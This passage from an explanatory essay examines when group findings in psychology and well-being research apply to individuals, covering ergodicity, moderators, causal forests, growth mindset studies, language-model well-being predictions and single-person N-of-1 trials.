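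Two measures often have different shares of variance between people, s₁ and s₂. In that case, √(s₁ × s₂) replaces s, and √((1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂)) replaces 1 − s. *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models* notes that the survey correlation equals the within-person correlation if neither measure varies between people.

More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. A survey ten times as large would only estimate the +0.18 more precisely. Recording ten evenings for each person and comparing people's averages would make the problem worse, because averaging removes most of the departures and leaves the usual levels. If the departures on different evenings are independent, the correlation rises to +0.45, even further from −0.3.

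A survey can also get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. *Repeated Measures Regression in Laboratory, Clinical and Environmental Research* illustrates this with body weight and cholesterol. Across people's averages, each extra unit of weight goes with 0.9 more units of cholesterol, but when one person gains a unit, their cholesterol rises by 3. If the variance of weight is 400 between people and 100 within them, a one-off survey gives a slope of 1.32, less than half the rise within a person. If the variance between people is only 200, the slope is 1.60. The slopes differ only because of who took part, since gaining weight has the same effect on a person in both samples.

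### How much the mathematics proves

Psychologists differ in how strong a conclusion they draw from this. Molenaar writes that when either condition fails there is "no lawful relation" between patterns across people and patterns within them. He and Campbell wrote in *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology* (2009) that, except on rare occasions, analyses of differences between people provide no information about the individual. Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, likewise regards variation between individuals as uninformative about variation within them. Hamaker and Schuurman make the weaker claim that, without ergodicity, generalising from the population to a person is "not without risk" and may lead to wrong conclusions.

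The mathematics supports the weaker claim. If a process is ergodic, all its statistics are the same across the group as within each person. A process is non-ergodic if even one statistic differs, so the others may still match or come close. Von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020) point out in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* that one person with a different pattern on one day would be enough to break the strict definition. A survey of a million people could fail for that reason and still describe nearly all of them very well. Children's growth isn't ergodic either, because their height and weight change over time, but someone who knows only that taller people tend to be heavier can safely guess that a child who has grown ten centimetres has put on weight.

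Researchers can also rearrange the mixing formula to see what they can learn from a survey about the within-person correlation when nobody has measured the between-person correlation. The between-person correlation must lie between −1 and 1, which sometimes narrows the range of possible within-person correlations.

| Survey correlation | Share of variance between people | Possible within-person correlation |
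|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 60% | Anything from −1 to 1 |
| 0.18 | 10% | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 0.50 to 1 |

Group data can therefore sometimes be informative. In the last two rows, the survey alone establishes that the two measures rise and fall together within people, at least on average. But a positive survey correlation guarantees this only if it is larger than the share of variance between people, and correlations in research on happiness are rarely that large. The correlation of 0.09 between mood and income is far too small, because income hardly changes from one day to the next and nearly all of its variation lies between people. For a typical survey finding about well-being, Uher's conclusion is nearly correct in practice if the assistant has no other information.

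An assistant usually has more to go on than a correlation between people. *What ergodicity means for you* (2024) uses simulations and analytic results to show that processes within people can be independent of differences between people. The formula likewise allows any between-person correlation to go with any within-person one. We need data to learn how often the two disagree in real life, by how much, and whether a plausible mechanism connects them. Borsboom and Haslbeck suggest writing a psychological theory as a formal model and working out which patterns it predicts at both levels. Researchers can then reject theories that get either level wrong. They accept that this is a weaker kind of inference than applying a between-person correlation directly to individuals, but it allows survey data to count as evidence about them.

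Some critics also doubt on biological grounds that people are alike. Uher, Arnulf and colleagues (2025), in *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, argue that in complex living systems different structures can perform the same function, so different mental processes can lead two people to the same behaviour. This makes it implausible that people are alike inside, but it also means that an assistant's advice can help two people for different reasons. A walk might cheer one person up because of the daylight and another because she meets her neighbours.

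### Allowing for the differences

In 2018 Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus reported that several sets of data on individuals were not ergodic, and wrote that group findings generalise to a person only if the process is ergodic. Janne Adolf and Eiko Fried replied the next year in a letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. They accept that psychological data are seldom ergodic as they stand, but reject the "only if". They describe a continuum of cases, and in many of these, group and individual findings agree once researchers account for particular differences between people or changes over time. Psychologists call this conditional equivalence.

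The drinking example is an easy case because, once the researcher subtracts each participant's usual number of drinks and usual anxiety from their scores, the remaining departures follow the same pattern in everyone. The correlation is then −0.3 whether the researcher compares different people on one evening or one person across many evenings. It would also apply to a newcomer who has never kept a diary, as long as she responds as the others do. Findings about groups can therefore describe what tends to happen within a person as well as differences between people. An assistant should usually prefer a study that follows 200 people for a month to a survey that questioned 20,000 people once, because the study can describe changes within a person.

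Other differences need other adjustments. Von Oertzen and colleagues mention gender, which differs between people, and seasonal effects, which change over time. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* describes the general aim as controlling for such factors until what remains is homogeneous and stationary.

The children in the classroom are a harder case. Subtracting their averages would still leave two groups whose effort changes in opposite directions, so a pooled correlation could be near zero and describe none of the children. The researcher would also have to know which children relax when they feel in control. Adolf and Fried acknowledge that the number of differences to account for, and whether the conclusion is still meaningful once they are accounted for, will depend on the phenomenon, the population and the time span. If a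 finding holds only for people who match the user on thirty characteristics, there may be no such people to provide the evidence. This is the reference class problem again, applied to patterns within a person instead of averages.

Adolf and Fried also point to randomisation, which accounts for differences that nobody has measured. They say it allows researchers to interpret a treatment effect as one within the average person, assuming things are stable over time. Assigning people by coin toss leaves no systematic difference in usual mood between the walkers and the others, so the mixing problem does not arise. The comparison remains fair even if effects vary widely between people and moods are not stationary. If everyone cheers up as spring arrives, for example, both groups do.

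Molenaar's argument is therefore much more damaging to the income surveys than to a good trial of walking. Trials still leave much uncertain about a particular user, because the average effect may not match anyone's own effect, as in case B of the walking example. The assumption of stability also matters, since a trial that ended after four weeks can't show whether the user would still benefit after a year. A difference between group means also doesn't show how an effect unfolds in any one person, for example whether a walk helps on the same evening or only after a week of better sleep.

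People who defend averages and people who follow Molenaar disagree partly because they use the word "exchangeable" differently. Molenaar says that standard methods treat people as exchangeable, meaning alike in every respect that matters to the analysis. Dawid uses the word for people whom a forecaster cannot tell apart, however different they really are. Someone can accept Molenaar's point that the average may misdescribe the woman who works from home, and still agree with Dawid that it is the best guess for someone who knows nothing particular about her. The assistant should not present that guess as a description of her. It can accurately say "this helped people on average in a trial", but "you'll feel better if you do this" goes beyond the evidence.

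### Checking whether a sample is ergodic

Researchers often blur that distinction. *Most psychological researchers assume their samples are ergodic* (Speelman, Parker and colleagues, 2024) examined a year of articles from three highly cited journals for what it calls the ergodic fallacy, assuming without checking that a group result holds for individuals. Uher and colleagues report that over 88% of the 326 articles drew general conclusions about "people" or "participants" from analyses of groups. The proportion was 93.3% in cognitive psychology, 89.3% in educational psychology and 77.9% in clinical psychology. Speelman and colleagues had predicted that it would be highest in cognitive psychology, where researchers tend to look for mechanisms that everyone shares.

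The article counts how researchers phrase their conclusions, but its title goes further than that. A psychologist who writes that people remembered more words after a rest may mean only that the average was higher, and would perhaps say so if asked. The count also doesn't show how many of the conclusions are false for most individuals. The wording still matters, because an assistant that summarises such articles will find sentences about "people" and can easily turn them into sentences about "you".

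Speelman and Marek McGann recommend counting how many participants showed an effect, and they accept a statement about "most individuals" if at least 80% did. Uher and colleagues report that researchers applied this test to nine well-known experiments that others had successfully repeated. In seven of them, more than 80% of participants showed the effect, and in the other two, 70% and 64% did. If an effect did not exist, about half of participants would still score in the predicted direction by chance, so 64% is not far above chance. The seven successes count against the view that group results are uninformative about individuals. However, the nine experiments are a favourable selection because their effects were already well established, and most happiness exercises have much weaker support.

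That test checked whether a single effect appeared in each participant, using experiments that measured each one under more than one condition. In *Toward a Psychology of Individuals*, Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen (2025) examine whole patterns of association instead. They introduce the Ergodicity Information Index, which estimates how much information researchers lose by describing everyone in a sample with one population pattern.

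To compute the index, researchers measure several variables, such as energy, worry and sociability, repeatedly in every participant. They draw a network for each person, in which a line joins two variables that are associated over time, and another network for the population. The index compares the complexity of the individual networks with that of the population network. In *ergoInfo*, a page of their software manual, Golino and Christensen explain that they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce a given piece of data. If 100 people all have the same network, a short program can store it once and repeat it, but if all the networks differ, the program must store each one. The method builds on *Algorithmic complexity of multiplex networks* (2019), which compares the complexity of a network with many layers to that of the single network obtained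 by merging them, and it treats each person as a layer.

A raw value of the index is hard to interpret, so the software compares it with values from artificial samples. EGAnet's *Bootstrap Test for the Ergodicity Information Index* describes the procedure.

1. For each person, keep the lines that appear only in that person's network and not in the population's.
2. Replace the lines that the person shares with the population by the same number of lines drawn at random from the population network.
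3. Compute the index for the resulting sample, and repeat the whole process 100 times or more.

The artificial people's networks share as many lines with the population network as the real people's do, but the shared lines are chosen at random. If the index for the real people is significantly lower than the indexes for the artificial people, the population network is good enough to describe everyone. Otherwise, the software classifies the process as non-ergodic.

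Golino and colleagues applied the method to one dataset on personality and one from neuroscience, and neither was ergodic. They then sorted the participants into groups with similar networks. Some of these groups were ergodic, meaning that a single network could represent every member of the group without a significant loss of information. In the neuroscience data, the method correctly separated young adults from older ones.

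"Ergodic" has a looser meaning here than in Molenaar's argument, where every person has to follow exactly the same model. The test also counts an unclear result as non-ergodic, so a study with few or noisy measurements could make people look more different than they are. The default setting can make people look more alike than they are, because it records only whether a line is present. A child who works harder when she feels in control and a child who relaxes when she does could end up with identical networks. Researchers can choose a setting that takes the weights of the lines into account.

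The groups are the most useful part of this for an assistant, since they suggest that a pattern can describe many people in a population even if it does not describe the population as a whole. But Golino and colleagues found the groups by measuring every participant many times, and an assistant does not have the repeated measurements needed to estimate a network for a user who has just typed her first question. It could place her in a group only if she mentions a characteristic that correlates with the pattern, as age did in the neuroscience data.

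## The view that findings should be narrowed to people like the user

Users often volunteer such characteristics. The woman who works from home has already said that she is 34 and sleeps badly, and a few more messages would probably reveal whether she lives alone and how healthy she is. Researchers who study heterogeneous treatment effects would use these facts to look for a walking trial's effect among participants like her, rather than rely on the trial's overall result.

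In *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021) argue that researchers should expect an intervention's effect to depend on who receives it and where, and should design studies to find out how. One of their examples is Opower, a company that told households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. In 17 experiments with about 600,000 households, these comparisons cut energy use by an average of 2%. When the programme reached another 8 million households, the average effect was much smaller. The first communities to join had been unusually prosperous and keen on saving energy, and some of their residents had heated swimming pools to turn down. The 2% average was accurate for the households in the experiments, but it would have misled anyone advising a family in a small rented flat.

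Most studies would not reveal a pattern like this. Bryan and colleagues cite a review of 154 studies of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. In 98% of the studies, researchers used whichever participants were easiest to recruit, and only 18% included even minimal information about characteristics that might alter the effect. An assistant will often have no evidence about whether a finding applies to a night-shift nurse.

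Doctors have been narrowing average results to particular kinds of patients for longer. Suppose a drug lowers everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter. If a patient has a 20% risk over the next ten years, the drug lowers it by 5 percentage points. If the risk is 4%, the drug lowers it by 1 point. If the drug also has a serious side effect in 2% of people, it may be a good choice for the first patient and a poor one for the second. The PATH Statement, a set of guidelines published in 2020 by David Kent and colleagues, recommends analysing trials by patients' predicted risk. Nobody has found a similarly simple rule for life satisfaction, so researchers have to estimate from data how an effect differs between kinds of people.

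### Estimating the effect for a kind of person

They want to know the conditional average treatment effect, which statisticians write as

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here X stands for the recorded characteristics, x for one user's values of them, and E for the mean over everyone who shares those values. Random assignment works within each such group as it does overall, so the difference between the mean scores of walkers and non-walkers in a group estimates walking's average effect in that group.

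The simplest method is a regression with a moderator, a characteristic that goes with a larger or smaller effect. If the moderator is poor sleep, the equation is:

life satisfaction = a + b × walk + c × poor sleep + d × walk × poor sleep

"Walk" is 1 for people assigned to walk and 0 for the others, and "poor sleep" is 1 for people who sleep badly and 0 for those who sleep well. In an invented trial, a is 7.0, b is 0.1, c is −1.0 and d is 0.4, which gives these average scores:

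| | No walk | Walk | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeps well | 7.0 | 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Sleeps badly | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |

If a quarter of the participants sleep badly, the average effect is 0.2 points, as in the earlier example. The interaction, d, is how much more poor sleepers gain from walking than the other participants do, and c is how much less satisfied poor sleepers are when nobody walks. A characteristic with a large c and a d of zero would help an assistant guess how satisfied someone is, but not whether walking would help them.

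A researcher who uses this method has to decide which moderators to test. Testing fifty of them, and then their combinations, would turn up some that look important by luck. In the 2010s, the economists Susan Athey and Guido Imbens and the statistician Stefan Wager developed the causal forest, a method that automates the search and guards against these chance findings.

1. Draw a random sample of the trial's participants and divide it into two halves.
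2. In the first half, try many ways of splitting people into two groups, such as under and over 40. Estimate the effect of walking in each group, and keep the split for which the two effects differ most. Split the resulting groups in the same way until they are small. The result is called a tree.
3. Sort the second half into the same groups, and estimate each group's effect from these people alone.
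4. Repeat this for thousands of random samples. To estimate the effect for a user, find the group she would belong to in each tree, and average those groups' effects.

This tree splits people by how much walking changes their satisfaction, whereas an ordinary decision tree splits them by how satisfied they are. Step 2 selects large differences, including some that are large only by chance, so estimates from the same people would be too extreme. The estimates therefore come from the second half, where a chance difference from the first half is unlikely to recur.

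### Choosing between two treatments

People with depression often have to choose between medication and a talking therapy, which work about equally well on average. DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *The Personalized Advantage Index*, tried to predict which would suit each patient better. They used a trial in which 50 patients received cognitive behavioural therapy and 104 received the antidepressant paroxetine. For each patient, they fitted an equation to data from the other 153 and used it to predict the patient's final symptom score under both treatments. The index is the difference between the two predictions.

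The equation included four characteristics, such as age and how severe the depression was at the start, that predicted how patients would fare in either treatment. It also included five moderators, which predicted a better result in one treatment than in the other. One patient was 56, unmarried and unemployed, had already tried two antidepressants, reported three stressful events and had no personality disorder. The table shows how the moderators changed this patient's predicted score for therapy, where negative numbers mean fewer symptoms.

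| | Change in the prediction for therapy |
|---|---|
| Overall difference between the treatments | −0.21 |
| Unmarried | +0.27 |
| Unemployed | −0.26 |
| Three stressful events | +0.11 |
| No personality disorder | −0.16 |
| Two earlier antidepressants | −0.11 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | −0.35 |

The terms that counted equally in both treatments added up to 3.96. The terms that depended on the treatment added up to −0.35 for therapy and +0.35 for medication. The equation predicts the square root of the symptom score, so the predicted score is (3.96 − 0.35)², or 13.0, for therapy and (3.96 + 0.35)², or 18.6, for medication. The index is therefore 5.6 points in favour of therapy. The British body that issues clinical guidelines regards a difference of 3 points as clinically significant.

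Patients had been randomly assigned to treatments, so DeRubeis and colleagues could compare those who happened to get the treatment the index favoured with those who got the other one. The first group ended up 1.8 points better off, which was not statistically significant. Among the 60% of patients with an index of at least 3, the difference was 3.6 points and was significant. *Precision medicine for long-term depression outcomes using the Personalized Advantage Index approach* reports a similar pattern for 151 patients who received one of two talking therapies. On another depression scale, the difference was 2.7 points across all patients, which was not significant, and 5.0 points among the 60% with the highest index, which was significant.

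The results of the 2014 study are probably somewhat inflated. DeRubeis and colleagues left each patient out when they calculated the weights in that patient's equation, but they had chosen the characteristics because they predicted outcomes in the same sample. Assigning new patients by the index would be a stricter test. The method also needs a trial that compared the two options and recorded the right characteristics. Such trials are hard to find even for depression, and an assistant is unlikely to find one for a user deciding between a choir and an evening class.

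### Who gains from growth mindset lessons

Researchers have argued about moderators most in studies of growth mindset lessons, which teach students that people can develop their intelligence. The National Study of Learning Mindsets enrolled about 12,000 students aged 14 and 15 from a random sample of American public schools and gave some of them a short online lesson. According to its main report in 2019, the lesson raised the grades of lower-achieving students by about a tenth of a grade point.

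Bryan and colleagues present this study as a model because its designers set out to learn where the lesson works. They included extra schools at the top and bottom of the achievement range, where they expected weak effects. The lesson reduced course failures in low- and middle-achieving schools but not in high-achieving ones, which probably had other ways to prevent them. It also worked better where other students' attitudes supported its message. The researchers planned these analyses in advance, and independent statisticians checked the results without knowing what the variables stood for.

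Other researchers doubt that growth mindset lessons do much for anyone. In a 2023 review, Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne found that none of the factors suggested by the theory significantly changed the effect, and that the average effect disappeared once they allowed for the quality of the studies. But Jeni Burnette and colleagues, in a review the same year, found that when schools delivered the lessons well, the effect on academic performance was 0.14 standard deviations in the groups that researchers had expected to benefit most, and 0.04 in other students. *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices* (Tipton, Bryan and colleagues, 2023) applied Burnette's methods to Macnamara and Burgoyne's data and again found a benefit in the expected groups. Neither side is disinterested, and David Yeager, who led the national study, is also an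 author of this reply.

Barnett and Macnamara (2023) make a different criticism in *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results*. They reanalysed three published studies and counted how many students' results matched the original researchers' claims. In some comparisons, they checked whether students who took the lesson did better than students who did not, and in others, whether a student's grades rose afterwards. Many students' results went against the claims. As with similar counts in well-known experiments, a match rate near 50% could be due to chance.

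However, the figure would also be near 50% if the lesson helped every student equally by a small amount. With an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, a student who took the lesson would get better grades than one who didn't only about 54% of the time. A student whose grades fell after the lesson might have done still worse without it. The counts therefore show that a lesson matters little compared with everything else that affects grades, but not that it harmed anyone. An assistant could reasonably suggest a free one-hour lesson to a teenager who is struggling at school, but it should not expect much to change.

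### Do moderators hold up?

Psychologists had tried something like a heterogeneity revolution before. In 1957 Lee Cronbach urged colleagues to match treatments to kinds of people. By 1975 he reported that studies of the same treatment kept finding different interactions between treatment and person, and he compared the search to a "hall of mirrors that extends to infinity". Von Hippel and Schuetze (2025), in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, retell this history and argue that the record has not improved much since. In four large projects that repeated published studies, about half of the average effects replicated, but only one in five interactions did. A review of clinical trials found 117 claims in study abstracts that a treatment worked differently in some subgroup. Researchers had tried to replicate only five of these claims, and none replicated.

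The main reason is that detecting interactions requires enormous samples. Von Hippel and Schuetze report that a typical moderator in psychology changes an effect by 0.05 standard deviations or less, which is at most 0.1 points if life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points. A trial needs about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 points. For the same chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference in effect between two equal halves of the sample, it needs about 50,000, or 16 times as many. Estimating the difference as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many people, because each half gives a less precise estimate than the whole sample and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors. The trial needs another four times as many because the difference is half as large as the average effect.

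In small samples, chance can easily look like real differences between groups. Von Hippel and Schuetze illustrate this with 92 teacher training programmes in Texas, ranked by how well their graduates' pupils read. The best and worst programmes seemed to raise or lower scores by nearly 0.2 standard deviations, and seven programmes differed significantly from the average. But with 92 tests, four or five would appear to differ significantly by luck alone. About three-quarters of the variation came from estimation error, and the true effects had a standard deviation of only about 0.02.

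Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which means pulling a noisy estimate towards the overall average, more strongly the noisier it is. Suppose 40 people in the walking trial resembled the user, and the walkers among them ended up one point more satisfied than the non-walkers, compared with an average effect of 0.2 points in the whole trial. With 20 people on each side, the variance of the estimate's error is 0.4. If the true effects in groups of this kind have a standard deviation of 0.2, and so a variance of 0.04, the group's result gets a weight of 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.4), or about 9%. The best estimate for people like her is 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.8, or 0.27 points, which is much closer to the average than to the group's result.

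Shrinkage removes much of the disagreement between people who rely on averages and people who want to narrow them. It keeps the estimate for a group near the population average when researchers know little about the group, and moves it toward the group's own results as evidence accumulates. It also makes the problem of choosing a reference class less severe, because an assistant can combine a broad class with a narrow one.

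Bryan and colleagues would reply that earlier searches failed because researchers used small, haphazard samples, and they want funders to pay for large panels that many researchers can share. Von Hippel and Schuetze agree that some differences are real and important. The first COVID-19 vaccines, for example, helped nearly everyone but helped older people most. Von Hippel and Schuetze are warier of claims that a treatment does nothing on average but helps some group. Some treatments do work this way. Lithium is useless to 99% of people but transforms the lives of some people with bipolar disorder. But when researchers repeated psychology experiments in many places, results varied less for effects that were smaller on average. An assistant should therefore be suspicious if an article reports that a programme failed overall but worked for, say, introverted women.

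Even a reliable moderator may not cause the difference in benefit. The invented trial randomised who walked, but not who slept badly. Perhaps poor sleepers gain more only because many of them sit indoors all day. The assistant can still use poor sleep as a clue to who will benefit, but the clue would mislead it about a postwoman who sleeps badly and already walks for a living. The growth mindset study also doesn't show that changing students' attitudes in an unsupportive school would make the lesson work there. Bryan and colleagues say that measured moderators cannot support strong causal conclusions of this kind, and suggest testing the idea with a second programme aimed at the school's most influential students.

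A further objection is that an average for a narrower group can still hide differences within that group. Poor sleepers in the invented trial gain 0.5 points on average, but some of them may gain nothing or be worse off. Narrowing helps more when the moderator explains more of the variation in effects. The table assumes that individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.4 points overall and that they follow bell curves with equal spreads within each group. Without any information about sleep, the user's chance of being worse off would be 31%, as in the earlier example.

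| | Poor sleepers gain 0.4 points more | Poor sleepers gain 0.1 points more |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation that sleep explains | 19% | 1% |
| Poor sleepers who end up worse off | 8% | 24% |
| Good sleepers who end up worse off | 39% | 33% |

In the first column, asking one question about sleep would be very useful, although it leaves four-fifths of the variation unexplained. In the second column, where the difference is the size that von Hippel and Schuetze describe as typical, the answer hardly matters. The table assumes a particular spread of individual effects, but researchers have only indirect evidence of that spread, such as whether scores are more spread out among people who had the treatment.

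### Who gains from happiness programmes?

The Big Joy Project, an online programme, is one of the largest studies of how the effects of well-being activities differ between people. Guevarra, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling a Brief Digital Well-Being Intervention (the Big Joy Project)*, analysed 17,598 participants from 169 countries and territories. For a week, participants spent 5 to 10 minutes a day on an activity such as listing things they were grateful for or doing something kind. On average, their emotional well-being rose by 0.48 standard deviations of the individual changes. It rose more among younger people, people with less education or more financial strain, and people who rated their social status lower. Black and Hispanic participants also improved more than white participants.

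The project had no control group, so, as with many of the British programmes, some participants may simply have been recovering from a bad week. If people with money worries have worse bad weeks, they would also recover by more, and financial strain would appear to moderate the programme's effect even if the programme had none. People who completed more activities improved more, but those who were already feeling better may have been more likely to carry on. Guevarra and colleagues call for a randomised trial. They also describe a 12-week programme called ENHANCE, in which well-being rose by 0.67 standard deviations during the programme but was only 0.30 higher than in people on a waiting list. The gap is large, although the two figures use different standard deviations and so are not strictly comparable.

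Earlier research doesn't settle who benefits either. Guevarra and colleagues cite one review in which older people gained more from positive psychology programmes, the opposite of their own result, and others in which age made no difference. Gkintoni and Vantarakis (2026), in *Toward Personalized Psychoeducational Interventions for Psychophysical Health*, reviewed 186 studies of programmes that teach psychological skills. In the 53 studies with usable figures, effects averaged 0.91 for clinical and vulnerable groups and 0.49 for community programmes. These averages come from different studies, which also varied in what they taught and how they measured results. None of the 186 reported a null result, which is hard to believe unless disappointing results went unpublished. Gkintoni and Vantarakis warn that the patterns cannot directly guide decisions about individuals.

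Differences between groups matter most when they change the advice. In England, some people who need social care can manage their own care budget. Zhang and Forder (2025), in *The effects of Direct Payments on the well-being of older adults in England*, cite earlier research in which this improved the quality of life of people with mental illness, but people over 65 reported lower psychological well-being. Researchers attributed the lower well-being to the worry of organising care and accounting for the money. An assistant that knew only the average could easily recommend the scheme to an anxious 80-year-old. Knowing the explanation is probably more useful to the assistant than knowing the age difference, because it could then ask whether she has a daughter who would do the paperwork.

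### How much does a profile reveal?

An assistant may eventually know far more about a user than her age and how she sleeps. Researchers have tested how well detailed profiles predict people's lives, but nearly all of these tests are about predicting how someone is doing, not what would help her. In terms of the walking equation, they test predictions of a person's score, not of how much a walk would add to it.

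Even the first task is hard. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave researchers thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 American families, collected between a child's birth and age 9. They asked the researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Many of the 160 teams used machine learning. The best predictions explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four predictors. In *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (2022), Ekaterina Oparina and colleagues analysed surveys of more than a million people and likewise found that machine learning predicted well-being only a little better than ordinary regression. But adding many more facts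 about each person roughly doubled the predictive power of both methods.

Language models can make such predictions without training on the survey. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues gave four models profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked how satisfied each person was with life. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for regressions fitted to the survey. Errors were largest for the least satisfied people, who may need advice most. The models gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt, and most gave too much to education. They also missed most of the differences between countries that personal characteristics could not explain, such as the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico and Colombia.

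An experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggests that language models extend findings to activities described in similar words. The researchers put fabricated research papers in the models' prompts, including a set in which people who listened to unicorn voices were more satisfied with life and people with a dinosaur companion were less satisfied. Three of the four models then predicted intermediate satisfaction for activities whose wording fell between these two, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles. A model that extends findings this way might apply a study of walking in a forest to walking on a treadmill. *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, the published version of the study, advises against substituting the models for people's own reports.

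Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six newer models on 93,901 people in September 2026. The models' predictions varied 24% to 60% less than people's real answers. Good predictions from limited information should vary less than the truth, so this is not necessarily a fault. If a profile explains a quarter of the variance in life satisfaction, the best possible predictions have half the standard deviation of the real scores. Powdthavee found that regressions also understated the spread. But an assistant that treated the predictions as facts would underestimate how many of its users are very unhappy.

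Powdthavee also took 2,000 profiles and gave each one all ten income levels in turn, leaving everything else unchanged. Claude Sonnet 5's prediction rose by 0.15 points for each step up in income. Across real profiles, where people with higher incomes also differ in other ways, its predictions had risen by 0.26 points per step. So a good part of the income pattern in the predictions came from other facts in the profiles. Even the 0.15 is not an estimate of what a raise would do for someone, because the edited profiles kept the same answers about going without food or medicine, which a raise might well change. Powdthavee also did not compare the predictions with people whose income had actually risen.

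App designers can easily confuse the two kinds of prediction. In *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts well-being from habits and circumstances. They tested ways of explaining its results to 1,252 participants, who rated how satisfied they were with the explanations. The researchers recommend explanations that emphasise "actionable behavioral levers". But, as with the survey of daily walkers, a habit can predict well-being without affecting it, and the experiment did not test whether acting on the explanations would help the participants.

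Profiles also do little to help predict how one person's answers will differ from another's. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined four sets of language models' predictions of people's survey answers, mostly on subjects other than well-being. The models mainly predicted how people in general would answer each question, and explained only 2% to 11% of the variation around the average answer. In all four sets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the models' predictions.

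The missing variation was mostly not random. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation around the average was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, such as whether a person likes jazz or dislikes coriander. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Richer profiles helped only a little. In another dataset, a model given people's age, sex and similar facts explained 2.2% of the variation around the average, and a model that also had their detailed answers to earlier surveys explained 4.4%. A regression based on the same records, but trained on other people's answers to the same questions, explained 9%, so the profiles contained useful information that the model did not use.

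Researchers can also group people by how they change instead of by their profiles. *When Average Isn't Good Enough* describes 51 psychiatric inpatients who reported their symptoms and psychological skills weekly for eight weeks. The average trend fitted individual patients poorly, so the researchers grouped patients whose scores changed in similar ways over time, and the groups differed in well-being at the end of treatment. With so few patients, the groups might not reappear in another hospital. An AI would also need repeated measurements of a new user to place them in a group, as it would with the groups that Golino and colleagues found.

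An assistant can ask a user how satisfied she is, and her answer will be better than any prediction from her profile. But she can't tell it how a month of daily walks would change that answer unless she has tried it.

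## The view that the user's own responses have to be tested

The simplest way for her to find out would be to walk every day for a month and see how she feels. Doctors have long tested treatments this way, and the results have often misled them. Around 1800, for example, people with rheumatism used a metal device called a tractor. John Haygarth, a doctor in Bath, compared it with a wooden imitation and showed that the supposed benefit came from patients' imaginations. *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) lists other reasons such tests can mislead. Patients want to please their doctors, and many would have recovered anyway. A useful treatment can also look useless if it only stops someone from getting worse.

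In *Determining Optimal Therapy*, Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues (1986) at McMaster University in Canada proposed a stricter test, a randomised trial on a single patient. They called it an N-of-1 trial because N is the usual symbol for the number of participants. They argued that routine treatment resembles an experiment but is very open to bias, while results from large trials can be hard to apply to one patient. Their first patient was a man whose asthma was poorly controlled although he was taking several drugs, including theophylline. He alternated between theophylline and a placebo without knowing which he was taking, and kept a diary of his symptoms. After two rounds he stopped because he thought the answer was obvious. His symptoms had been much worse on theophylline, and they stayed better after he gave it up.

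The McMaster group then set up a service for other doctors' patients. Mirza and colleagues report that it completed 57 trials within two years and reached a definite answer in 88% of them. The service later closed because pharmacists found matching placebos laborious to prepare and doctors found the trials too time-consuming. Phones have since made such trials much easier to run, and a trial of walking doesn't need a pharmacist to prepare placebos.

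### How a trial on one person works

*Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2026) describes the design in detail. For the woman who works from home, a trial could go as follows.

1. Choose the options and the outcome. She compares a daily walk with her usual routine, and rates each evening how satisfied she was with the day, from 0 to 10. She also decides in advance how large a gain would justify the time. If she tracked mood, sleep, energy and patience and then picked whichever had improved most, something would nearly always seem to work.
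2. Randomise the periods. She divides eight weeks into four pairs and tosses a coin to decide which week of each pair has the walks. If she walked throughout April and not at all in May, she could not tell the effect of walking from the effect of spring.
3. Allow for washout, the time it takes for one option's effects to wear off. If a walk still affects her the next day, she can leave out the first rating of every week.
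4. Hide which option is in use, if possible. A capsule can conceal a drug, but nothing can conceal a walk.
5. Measure repeatedly. She answers the same question at the same time every evening, including on bad days, and notes whether she actually walked.
6. Analyse the results. She averages each week's ratings, subtracts the week without walks from the week with walks in each pair, and averages the four differences.

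She has to try each option more than once, because one good week with walks might have been good for other reasons. Konigorski and colleagues note that people who seem to respond to a treatment the first time often fail to respond the second time.

Randomisation works here as it does in an ordinary trial, except that it balances weeks instead of people. Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, compare the design to an ideal experiment in which someone takes a treatment, then goes back in time and lives through the same period without it. An N-of-1 trial falls short of that ideal only because the person may have changed in the meantime. It still can't show what tonight's walk will do, because it estimates the average effect on her over weeks like the ones she tested.

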